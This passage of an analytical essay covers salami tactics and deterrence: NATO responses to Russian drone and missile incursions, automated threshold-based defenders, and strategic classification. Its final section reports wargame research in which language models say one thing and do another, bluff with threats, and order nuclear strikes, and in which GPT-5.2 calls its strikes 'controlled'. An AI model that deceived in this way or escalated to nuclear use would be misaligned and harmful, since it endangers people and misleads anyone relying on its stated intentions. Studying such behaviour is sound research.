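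These results are now weak evidence. In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's colleagues report on the data behind their joint papers, that he no longer stands by the paper. A direct replication of one of its studies, in which he took part, did not confirm the original result. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's experiments, and that he never had the raw data.

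Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Particle.news' *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations* reports that the university's investigation had concluded she manipulated data in at least four studies between 2012 and 2020. She denies this and has sued. Those studies came after the penny-jar work, so the finding is not evidence for or against that work.

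One weakness of the design was that a participant who knew the estimate was false still gained slightly by approving it. Signing for $14 earned 56 cents, while the one-in-ten chance of losing $5 was an expected loss of 50 cents. Other research casts doubt on the broader idea of a slippery slope. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs described four experiments in which people were more likely to act corruptly when a serious opportunity came all at once than when they approached it in stages. However, those experiments tested people's own honesty, not how they judge somebody else's.

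A defender can go wrong without any such bias. The defender in the earlier numerical example noticed every slice and still gave way. The better argument for a fixed starting point is arithmetical, since the stakes grow with every slice while a single response could still recover them all.

International lawyers have a similar argument. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a mere frontier incident is not an armed attack. A challenger could therefore send raid after raid without ever giving its victim the right of self-defence. Some governments and lawyers answer with the "accumulation of events" argument, which treats a series of small attacks as one large one.

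The Court has considered this argument without clearly accepting or rejecting it. In 1987 and 1988 the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American frigate. In 2003 the judges found that these and other incidents, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack on the United States. The United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the missile or the mine. Two years later the Court considered a series of rebel raids into Uganda from the Congo, and found that they could not be attributed to the Congolese government even if they counted as one attack. A defender can add up only the incidents it can attribute to the challenger, so deniable steps are left out of the total.

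Governments can also abuse the argument. In March 1964 British aircraft attacked a fort at Harib in Yemen, and Britain told the Security Council that this was a defensive response to a series of Yemeni raids on territory under British protection. The Council deplored the attack and condemned reprisals. A state that is allowed to add up old grievances can choose a convenient moment and use much more force than the latest raid would justify.

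NATO applied the idea to cyber attacks at its Brussels summit in June 2021. Its leaders declared that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack, and that they would decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5, the alliance's promise of collective defence. Keeping each attack small may therefore not protect a challenger. But the leaders did not say when they would start counting, over what period, or what total would amount to an armed attack. When Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services in July 2022, Albania considered invoking Article 5 but broke off relations with Iran instead.

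The main difficulty with counting small steps is agreeing on when the count starts. Each side will choose a date that makes the other look like the one advancing, as both did in Berlin in 1948. Another difficulty is that the step that takes the total past the limit may be a single patrol, and a defender that goes to war at that moment will seem to be fighting over the patrol. The defender can reduce this second problem by publishing the running total long before it intends to act.

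### A response the size of the slice

A defender can also break up its threat to match the challenger's steps. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling gave the example of a government that wants to stop a recipient misusing its foreign aid. Ending the aid completely may hurt both sides so much that the recipient ignores the threat. But the donor can easily cut the aid a little for each small misuse. The first few cuts also help the donor by teaching the recipient to expect more cuts if the misuse continues.

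Maass's inequality shows why this helps. In the worked example, war was worth fighting only if the defender expected a loss of more than 50. Suppose the defender also has a milder response, such as a trade restriction, that harms it by only 2 and has a one-in-four chance of success. It will then respond to any loss above 8 (2 divided by a quarter), which includes a single slice of 10. If the restriction also harms the challenger by more than 10, the slice is not worth taking.

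In *Salami Tactics*, Maass recommends that governments prepare a range of such responses in advance, including sanctions, cyber operations and small seizures of unrelated targets. He thinks Spanish Florida is a better guide than Cold War Berlin to the disputes on Russia's western border and in the waters around China, because outside powers have only peripheral interests there and will not want a war. In a U.S. Army War College article on faits accomplis, Brandon Colas calls a related idea "broadening the quarrel". He gives the speculative example that the United States could respond to Chinese expansion in the South China Sea by cutting visas for Chinese students.

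One objection to penalties is that a challenger may accept them and take the step anyway. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa, some of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents rose, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see the extra time as something they could buy. Governments probably feel less guilt than parents, but they can also decide that a step is worth the penalty. Russia kept Crimea after 2014 even though sanctions did it a good deal of harm.

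A larger penalty would stop more challengers, but it would usually hurt the defender more too, and the defender has to impose it again for every step. Members of an alliance also have to agree each time. The European Union's main economic sanctions on Russia lapse after six months unless every member state agrees to renew them. A mild response may also reassure the challenger that the defender has ruled out anything stronger.

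### A risk in every slice

A defender that would not start a war over a small slice may still be able to create a small chance of one. Suppose the challenger would gain 10 from a slice and lose 200 in a war. It should hold back if the chance of war is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 200 is 10. If the defender would lose 30 in a war, its expected loss at a 5 per cent risk is 1.5. That is more than the 0.3 it can expect to save on that one slice, but the loss is small enough that the defender might accept it to discourage the next slices.

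The risk of war also builds up with each step. A challenger that takes ten slices, with a 5 per cent chance of war each time, has about a 40 per cent chance of ending up at war. If every step carries the same risk whatever its size, smaller slices lose their usual advantage and raise the total risk, because the challenger needs more of them. Twenty slices half as large would raise the chance of war to 64 per cent.

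Schelling compared this sort of threat to a booby trap placed at random. The person who lays the trap does not decide later whether it goes off, so the challenger cannot count on a change of heart. Such a threat is hard to arrange because the defender has to give up that later decision. A president could announce that he will roll dice after each slice and go to war on a certain number, but if that number came up he would have every reason to ignore it.

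A believable risk therefore has to come from something that leaders do not fully control. Ships and aircraft can operate close to the other side's, junior officers can have authority to fire, and alerts can leave less time to reconsider. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot. The same day, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen these incidents, and both had reason to worry about what would happen next.

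Most accidents do not lead to war, though, because governments that want to avoid war usually have several chances to stop escalating. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the 24 American crew members for 11 days, until the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter.

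A challenger can learn from such quiet endings. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the defender has laid a trap, and that such a trap would start a war one time in ten. The challenger then faces what it believes is a 5 per cent risk of war, just enough to make it hesitate over a slice worth 10. If it goes ahead and nothing happens, its estimate of the risk falls to about 4.7 per cent, and the next slice looks worth taking. A random threat can therefore weaken by luck, even when the trap is real.

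The larger objection is that the threat may lead to a war that the defender would also suffer. Over ten slices, the defender's expected loss from war rises from 1.5 to about 12. Its allies share the danger without having agreed to it, and a trap that officers cannot override will also go off when a pilot gets lost. This kind of threat suits a defender that expects to make it once or twice, but it is dangerous in a dispute that lasts for decades.

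### Preventing the gain

Maass prefers deterrence by denial, which means stopping the challenger from taking the slice rather than punishing it afterward. He suggests fortifying important points, watching likely targets closely, and planning how to slow an invader down. The rebels at Baton Rouge and the unmarked soldiers in Crimea both caught the local authorities unprepared and took control before anyone could respond. If the defender has time to respond, the challenger must decide whether to start a fight. Maass adds that the preparations should be visible so that the challenger considers them before it moves.

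Defending a place properly takes a lot of troops, so governments often send a small number as a tripwire. Altman views tripwires favourably as a defence against land grabs. A challenger that wants territory without a war looks for a place it can occupy without firing on anybody. Even a few soldiers can remove that option, as long as they occupy the places the challenger might take. Colas, of the U.S. Army War College, noted that most land grabs since 1990 in Altman's data hit territory without a garrison. He also concluded from Altman's research that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to defeat it.

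The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued from the historical record in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small deployments do not reliably deter attacks. A few hundred soldiers cannot stop a determined invader, so the attacker can still hope for a quick victory. The soldiers' deaths may not bring their country into a war, either. After a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in October 1983, President Reagan promised to stay, but he withdrew the rest of the force from the city within about four months.

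The two views partly concern different attackers. A challenger that hopes to avoid war has good reason to stay away from foreign soldiers, while one that has already accepted war can overrun them. The low number of land grabs against garrisons cannot show which view is right, because governments tend to put troops in the places they value most. A fair test would need places of similar value where a government stationed troops for unrelated reasons.

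A careful challenger can also try to take the ground without killing anyone. When Argentina invaded the Falklands in April 1982, its commanders had orders to avoid British casualties. The small garrison of marines had not deterred the invasion, and it surrendered without any British deaths. Argentina had tried to avoid giving Britain an emotional reason to fight, but Britain sent a fleet anyway.

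In 2016 NATO decided to send four battalions, each of roughly a thousand soldiers, to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Maass thinks such forces are most useful if they strengthen the local defence rather than just serve as a tripwire. That takes much more than four battalions. David Shlapak and Michael Johnson (2016) of RAND, an American research organisation, ran war games in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in 60 hours or less. They estimated that NATO would need about seven brigades, including three heavy armoured ones, to prevent a rapid defeat.

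Few governments will make that effort for a place they care little about, and those are the places where salami tactics work best. Maass acknowledges this dilemma. If a defender fortifies one reef, the challenger may also move on to the next. Denial therefore works best where geography leaves only a few places to protect, or where protection is cheap enough to use everywhere.

### Choosing which slices to concede

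No defender can resist every small step, so it has to choose which ones to resist. People who argue against conceding anything usually cite Munich, where Britain and France gave Hitler the Sudetenland, only to be at war with Germany a year later. Anthony Eden, who had suggested bargaining away the Rhineland in 1936, was prime minister when Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal twenty years later. He thought he was facing another Hitler or Mussolini, and he joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt. American financial pressure soon forced Britain to stop. In July 1965 President Johnson also cited Munich when he announced that he was sending more troops to Vietnam.

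In *Salami Tactics*, Maass writes that Hitler's advance shows how small concessions can build up into a serious threat, even though politicians have often "stretched and strained" the Munich analogy. He also gives an American example, in which an interest in trading on the Mississippi grew into control of New Orleans and then Florida. He advises defenders to work out where a series of slices would begin to threaten something vital, and to stop the series before that point.

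A defender who treats every small step as another Munich will usually be wrong, because most challengers have limited aims. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 15 per cent of challengers want the whole territory, worth 100, and the rest will stop after one slice worth 10. War does the defender 30 in harm and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

| Defender's policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Fight over the first slice every time | 39.4 |
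| Never fight | 23.5 |
| Concede the first slice and fight over the second | 19.9 |

Fighting over the first slice is the worst policy here, even worse than never fighting, because the defender goes to war with many challengers who would have stopped there. Conceding the first slice and fighting over the second does best because the defender can tell what the challenger wants by whether it takes a second slice. This works only if challengers with limited aims stop promptly and losing the first slice does not make the rest of the territory much harder to defend.

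The table leaves out what other countries might learn from the concession, which political scientists disagree about. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders in several major crises judged an opponent by its present strength and interests and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Hitler's remark about the "little worms" he had met at Munich seems to be evidence against this, although Press argued that German assessments rested mainly on the military balance. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) studied many more disputes and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. If they are right, a concession can lead other countries to challenge the defender even when this challenger wants nothing more.

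A defender can limit the damage by conceding openly and asking for something in return. It might get a treaty, a marked boundary or access for inspectors, any of which would make the next step easier to recognise. If it says nothing, it gets none of these, and the challenger has a precedent. The defender must also decide whether the other side took a deliberate step, which has been one of NATO's hardest problems.

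### Drones and missiles over NATO territory

On the night of 9 September 2025 about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several, and Russia denied that it intended to attack Poland. On 10 September Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, according to Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4*. Any member that feels threatened can ask for these talks, which do not commit anyone to fight. Later that month three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members.

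These incursions take no territory from Poland, but if they are salami tactics, they give Russia a precedent, because each one that passes without much response makes the next look more normal. Russia may also be using them to test NATO's radar and its politics. UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026) counts at least eight earlier incidents in Poland since February 2022, most of which appeared to be part of attacks on Ukraine. A cruise missile spent 39 seconds in Polish airspace in March 2024, and a drone flew more than 200 km into the country in August 2025.

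The same list shows the danger of responding too quickly. In November 2022 an explosion killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and some early reports blamed a Russian missile. Investigators traced the deaths to Ukraine's air defence against a Russian attack. If NATO had immediately struck a Russian launcher, it would have retaliated for deaths Russia had not directly caused.

For years, Romania responded cautiously to drones entering its airspace. It scrambled jets, collected debris and protested, but did not use a 2025 law that allowed it to shoot drones down. In May 2026 a drone hit an apartment block in Galati and injured a mother and child. Starting on 24 July, Romanian F-16s shot down three drones in three days, according to ABC News' *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (2026). Romania identified them as Russian and expelled a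 Russian diplomat. By then at least 19 drones had entered its airspace that year. The military analyst Radu Tudor thought the injuries in Galati had been "a kind of psychological trigger".

Shooting down a drone matches the size of the attacker's step about as closely as a defender can. It kills no crew, stays within the defender's own territory and prevents the harm. It can still be expensive if a fighter fires a missile that costs many times more than the drone, so Romania and Poland have also acquired a system that uses small drones to intercept others.

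The incursions continued. NATO ambassadors met on 12 August and held Russia fully responsible for the violations in Poland and Romania, as Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace*. Four days later a NATO fighter shot down another apparently Russian drone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Suspected Russian drone shot down in NATO airspace in Romania*. The shootdowns protected people on the ground, and nobody knows how many drones would have come without them, so the continued incursions don't show that the shootdowns failed. If the drones were straying by accident, a threat could reduce their number only by making Russia more careful about where it sends them.

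Some of the drones were not Russian. In May 2026 a Romanian pilot shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes a similar incident at the start of September, when a drone entered Estonia during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia. NATO jets took off but did not fire, and the drone did no damage. A defender can shoot down an intruder without knowing who sent it, but should be more certain who did before punishing anyone.

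On 20 November three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles fell in southeastern Poland, about 35 km from an exercise by European troops preparing for a possible post-war mission to Ukraine. Poland's defence minister called the timing deliberate, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Moldova, Finland report Russian airspace violations*, and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, said it was probably an intentional provocation. The exercise gives Russia a plausible motive. But the missiles arrived during a large attack on western Ukraine, and at least one other Kh-101 had crashed in Poland in July.

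A Swedish pilot on patrol had NATO's permission to shoot at one of the missiles but did not fire, because bad weather kept him from identifying it. The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026) reports this, citing the Kyiv Post. If the account is accurate, political permission was not the obstacle that night. Poland's most senior general, Wiesław Kukuła, has warned that NATO lacks the air defences to handle Russian threats, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NATO lacks air defense to handle Russian threats, Polish defense chief warns*. He also worried about a lack of "common allied determination".

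NATO responded by sending an airborne radar plane and considering what else to deploy, according to its 23 November statement (Enikos, *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO*, 2026). Poland wanted more, and in early December it urged its allies to find ways to destroy missiles and drones before they land (ABC News, *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land*, 2026). Its foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, had argued that shooting them down over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would count as self-defence. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said there was "no consensus" on this (ABC News, *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO*, 2026).

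Sikorski's proposal would give pilots and missile crews more time, and debris would fall on fewer Polish homes. But NATO forces would be firing into the airspace of a country at war, where they might hit a Ukrainian aircraft or a missile that was never going to reach Poland. Sikorski was cautious about the damage.

Turkey took a firmer line with Russian aircraft in 2015. It announced its limits, warned Russia repeatedly and authorised its pilots to fire. On 24 November, they shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. Russia responded with trade restrictions but did not go to war. The Defence24 commentary *Poland yesterday, Finland and Estonia today. More aircraft will enter NATO airspace* cautions against comparing this case directly with the current incursions, since the Russian bomber was flying combat missions and NATO now operates under peacetime rules that require it to assess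 each incident separately. But it warns that Russia may take the lack of clear rules as permission to continue.

A pilot has to assess each object separately to decide whether it is a missile, a lost drone or a rescue helicopter, but this is a poor way for governments to judge a series of incursions, because they can find an innocent explanation for almost any single incident. Governments could jointly count the incursions that investigators have traced to Russia and announce in advance which extra defences or sanctions would follow as the total rose. They would not have to prove that Russia intended each one, and an accident would bring only a small response.

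Such a plan would still need agreement among 32 members, and they have found even smaller steps difficult. Diplomats told Reuters, in comments cited by Defence24, that after the missiles fell in November, some European governments held back from requesting Article 4 consultations because they were unsure how much support the United States would offer. Those governments may have feared that a weak result from a formal meeting would show Russia how little the allies could agree on.

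## Would an artificial agent with exact thresholds be harder to wear down?

A computer program could add up incursions and impose an agreed penalty without first finding out what 32 governments would support. Suppose a defender hands its decision to such an artificial agent. The agent measures the harm a challenger does and responds when the measured harm reaches a threshold, T.

Unlike a government, such an agent has an exact threshold, can keep a complete record, and acts automatically. Outsiders may also be able to read its rules. These properties affect a challenger's chances differently, and the exact threshold matters less than one might expect.

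### Four rules

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 10 and each of the challenger's steps does 9.9 in harm. Whether the agent ever carries out its threat then depends on whether it compares T with the harm from each step or with the total harm so far.

| Rule | What triggers a response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step | A single step of 10 or more | Agent never responds and has lost 99 after ten steps |
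| Cumulative | A total of 10 or more since the start | Agent responds at the second step, when the total reaches 19.8 |
| Cumulative, with a 30-day memory | A total of 10 or more in the past 30 days | Agent never responds if the challenger waits 31 days between steps, and has lost 99 in about nine months |
| Randomised | A single step at or above a number drawn afresh each time between 0 and 20 | Each step has a 49.5 per cent chance of a response, and the challenger completes ten steps about once in 900 attempts |

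The first three rules are equally exact. The per-step agent could measure harm to a thousandth of a unit and still lose everything, because no single step reaches 10. The cumulative agent does better because it has a record of the first step. A challenger that knows the threshold can still take 9.9 and stop, but only once. An agent with a 30-day memory limits how fast the challenger can advance but not how far.

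The randomised rule leaves no safe step size, and taking smaller steps barely helps the challenger. A hundred steps of 0.99 would all get through about 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for ten steps of 9.9. For the rule to work, the agent has to draw a new number each time, because a challenger that got away with one step of 9.9 against a fixed number would know that every later step of that size was safe. The range also has to start at zero, which means the agent will sometimes retaliate over almost nothing. If the agent drew numbers between 5 and 15, steps of 4.9 would never trigger a response.

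### Keeping the record

A complete record removes some of the weaknesses that challengers exploit in people. The stored total stays the same when ministers leave office, and the tenth patrol adds as much to it as the first, even though officials have got used to patrols by then.

But a program can show something like habituation if it compares each month with the one before. Suppose it responds only when the number of patrols rises by more than 20 per cent in a month. A challenger that starts with 10 patrols a month and adds 10 per cent each month will be sending about 31 a month after a year, without triggering a response. Designers have good reason to build programs this way, because normal levels of activity change.

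An agent that counts every past harm may eventually respond to a trivial mishap. If a careless neighbour accidentally does 0.1 in harm each month, the total will reach a threshold T of 10 after a little more than eight years. One solution is to forgive a fixed amount, say 0.1 a month. A determined challenger could then do about 22 in harm over ten years, compared with more than 1,100 if the agent forgot everything after 30 days. How an agent forgets can therefore matter much more than where it sets T.

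The designers must also decide which challengers' harm to add together. If the agent keeps a separate total for each challenger, ten challengers can take 9.9 each without being punished, and a single challenger can do the same through ten front companies. If the agent keeps one total for everybody, it would punish whoever crossed the threshold partly for what others had done.

Finally, the record contains only the harm that the instruments detect. If they miss any harm below 0.5, 250 steps of 0.4 can do a total harm of 100 without adding anything to the record. A cumulative rule is therefore no better than a per-step rule against steps too small to detect.

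### Responding automatically

A government will seldom go to war over the last fraction of a unit, but an automatic agent responds at the threshold it declared, without reconsidering. If that threshold is 10 units, a challenger that has already taken 9.9 must weigh the gain from another 0.2 against the whole response, so even a slight crossing isn't worth it.

This advantage comes from automation rather than exactness. Netanyahu's line on Iran's uranium was fairly exact, but ministers still had to decide whether to act. A minefield responds automatically without measuring anything precisely. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, cites survey experiments suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control.

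But the agent acts on measured harm, and measurements contain errors. Suppose it takes a reading every day, with independent, normally distributed errors that are typically about 0.5 in either direction. A challenger that stops at a true total of 9.9 has about a 42 per cent chance of triggering a response the next day. If it stops at 9, the chance is only about 2 per cent a day, but that adds up to about 50 per cent over a month.

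Because the agent's readings contain errors, a cautious challenger will stop well short of the threshold, which suits the defender. But if the challenger expects punishment even when it stays below the threshold, it has less reason to stay below it. The agent could reduce the errors by averaging several days' readings, but it would respond more slowly.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm to his superiors. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A program that accepted every reading above its threshold would have passed on the warning as genuine.

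This danger is smaller if the automatic response is mild and reversible, such as a fee or a temporary trade restriction, because a mistake then does little damage. But there is less need to automate a mild response, because a government is more willing to carry it out itself.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Choosing the threshold is like a doctor deciding how strong a test result must be to count as disease. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, applies the methods that researchers use for such tests to a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate. Each member votes to retaliate with probability p after a real attack and probability q after a false alarm. The coalition retaliates if enough members vote for it.

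One of the cases Aambø considers has four equal members, with p at 0.75 and q at 0.10. If their votes are independent, the probabilities are as follows:

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 0.01% |

Let R be the probability of retaliation after a real attack, B the attacker's benefit if nobody retaliates, and C its loss if somebody does. The attacker expects (1 − R)B − RC from attacking, so it attacks if R is less than B/(B + C). When two votes are enough to retaliate, attacking is worthwhile only if the benefit is almost 19 times the loss. When all four members must agree, it is worthwhile even if the benefit is only half the loss.

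Aambø repeated the calculation for 13 combinations of p and q that gave members a reasonable chance of telling an attack from a false alarm. When retaliation required two votes out of four, the coalition retaliated on average after 92 per cent of real attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms. Aambø concludes that deterrence would be quite credible in most situations. But a 12 per cent error rate is worrying for a coalition with nuclear weapons. If it faced ten independent false alarms, it would have about a 72 per cent chance of retaliating wrongly at least once.

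The attacker in this model moves only once, so the model does not cover salami tactics directly. But a small, ambiguous step would presumably convince fewer members than an open attack. If p fell from 0.75 to 0.40, the chance of retaliation would drop from 95 to 52 per cent with two votes required, and from 74 to 18 per cent with three. Requiring only one vote would raise the chance to 87 per cent, but the coalition would then retaliate after about a third of false alarms. To stop small steps, a defender therefore has to accept more mistaken retaliation or find better evidence.

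Voting helps here because the members make different mistakes. Aambø assumes that their errors are independent, but acknowledges that real allies share intelligence and influence one another. The errors of artificial agents could be even less independent. Four copies of the same program, given the same data, would make the same errors. They would retaliate after 75 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of false alarms, however many votes the rule required. Four programs with different designs and separate sensors would come closer to the numbers in the table.

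### When the challenger knows the rule

A challenger may be able to discover a program's threshold much more easily than a government's. It might read the number in the code or infer it from past responses. If it has a copy of the program, it can also test the copy in private, which it can't do with a government. Suppose a per-step threshold lies between 0 and 100. By trying 50 first and then halving the remaining range each time, the challenger can locate the threshold to within one unit in seven tests.

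Publishing a rule is dangerous mainly when the rule has a gap, such as judging each step separately. A challenger who learns that an agent responds only to single steps of 10 or more can take everything in steps of 9.9. If the agent instead tracks the running total and measures it accurately, the challenger can take only 9.9 in all.

Publishing an agent's code can also make a commitment more believable. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, a player can submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one. A defender's code could similarly prove to a challenger that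 the agent will respond. But the code proves little if the defender can replace it after the challenger has read it.

Researchers on strategic classification study what happens when people know the rule used to judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. The "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. The "Contestant" can then alter its application, and does so if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. The Jury wants to judge applicants as they were before they altered anything.

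Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on this basis, parents can buy books and leave them unread in the attic. The number of books was a useful proxy for something harder to measure, but it becomes less useful once people have a reason to change it. This is often called Goodhart's law. An artificial agent that measures the wrong thing has the same problem Israel had with its limit on uranium, and measuring more precisely does not fix it.

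Hardt and colleagues found that the Jury can often allow for this behaviour. They gave an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when prices are "separable", meaning that the price of an alteration is a value set by where the applicant ends up minus a value set by where it started, or zero if the result is negative. For example, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the extra 50. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best rule in that case is always a threshold. For general prices, no efficient method can reliably come close to the best rule, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard one on spam-review data from a Brazilian social network, even with only a little gaming.

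*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example of such an adjustment. Applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by three points takes exactly as much effort as acceptance is worth, so nobody raises it by more than two. If the pass mark is 50, applicants with 48 and 49 also get in. A pass mark of 52 keeps them out and still admits everyone who is qualified, but applicants with 50 and 51 now have to work to raise scores that already qualified them.

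A defender could make the same adjustment. If a challenger can hide up to 2 units of harm in total, the agent can keep the true total below 10 by responding when the measured total reaches 8. A harmless neighbour near the threshold then has to be more careful. The method fails if the challenger can hide 2 units in every step, because steps of that size add nothing to the measured total. Strategic classification does not deal with this problem, since each applicant is judged only once.

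### Secret and random thresholds

Secrecy may not protect a defender's threshold. Hardt and colleagues warned that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that secrecy can even backfire. In their model, a decision-maker judges applicants one at a time and learns from its mistakes. The applicants cannot see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past rules, weighted toward recent ones.

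The weight is multiplied by γ with each step into the past. In the worst cases, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In others, the multiplier is about the number of starting points from which an applicant could end up looking the same. Applicants who don't know the rule may change their applications needlessly, which makes it harder for the decision-maker to tell what those applicants were originally like.

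These worst-case results apply to a decision-maker that is still learning whom to accept. A defender that already knows what it wants to protect has less to lose from keeping its threshold secret. But the assumption about applicants fits salami tactics well, because a challenger that cannot see the current threshold will judge by how the defender responded last time. Secrecy therefore protects an agent only if its past behaviour reveals little.

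The defender could instead randomise. With an exact threshold of 10, a challenger that trims its measured harm from 10.1 to 9.9 avoids the entire response. The same reduction gains the challenger much less if the chance of a response rises gradually with the harm.

Braverman and Garg show the effect in a simple case. Half the applicants are qualified, and the rest can pass as qualified by giving up half of what acceptance is worth. Under any fixed rule, the judge ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, and so gets half the cases wrong. If the judge instead always accepts applicants who look qualified and accepts the others half the time, pretending raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 50 to 100 per cent. That gain is worth no more than what the applicant gives up, so nobody pretends and the judge gets 75 per cent of cases right.

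More generally, Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, found that the best randomised rule is sometimes more accurate than the best fixed one. It is never less accurate, because a fixed rule is a randomised rule in which every probability is 0 or 1.

A randomised rule is hard to keep to. Once nobody is pretending, the judge in Braverman and Garg's example could get every case right by rejecting everyone who looks unqualified, but applicants who expect this will pretend after all. Braverman and Garg prove that a randomised rule that beats every fixed rule always leaves the judge with this kind of temptation. The president who promised to roll dice has the same problem. A program has no such temptation, so it can keep rolling the dice as long as its owners don't interfere.

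They may not want to rely on randomised rules, however. Aambø left such rules out of the model of collective retaliation because they seemed very unlikely to be viable for that kind of decision. Braverman and Garg suggest that noisy information may be a more practical alternative. In one of their examples, a judge with a fixed rule does better with noisy information than with exact information. An institution may also find it easier to restrict the data it collects than to ignore what it knows. An agent with slightly blurred sensors could therefore sometimes deter better than one that measures perfectly, although blurred sensors also cause false alarms.

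### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An agent built on a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, may have no single number like T that anyone could read. If its instructions are to respond to "serious" harm, it has to interpret the word in each case. Payne tested three such models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in games between the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

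On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described only in words. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead was large enough. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that made the move knew that the escalation was an accident.

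Threats seldom worked. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from warnings to strikes, that had an observable follow-up, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and 27 per cent led to de-escalation. GPT-5.2 made 241 of those threats but often failed to back them up.

Rivals exploited this restraint in the nine games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 usually signalled caution and acted on it, so the other models learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found a similar pattern in 2025, in nearly 32,000 decisions by language models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, which was disastrous against hostile opponents.

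The game that came closest to salami tactics was GPT-5.2 against itself. One side slowly lost territory for 40 turns, and neither went further than nuclear warnings. The losing side wrote that it wanted to preserve its alliance while staying far from the nuclear threshold. Still, it finished only 0.48 behind, on a scale where a lead of 5 would have ended the game.

GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games that had a deadline. In one, it had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would go no further than conventional war. GPT-5.2 then ordered several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. A challenger that had inferred its threshold from those 18 turns would have been badly wrong, because the threshold depended on how much time was left. GPT-5.2 described the strikes it had chosen as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", so a challenger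 can learn little from such descriptions about where such an agent will stop.

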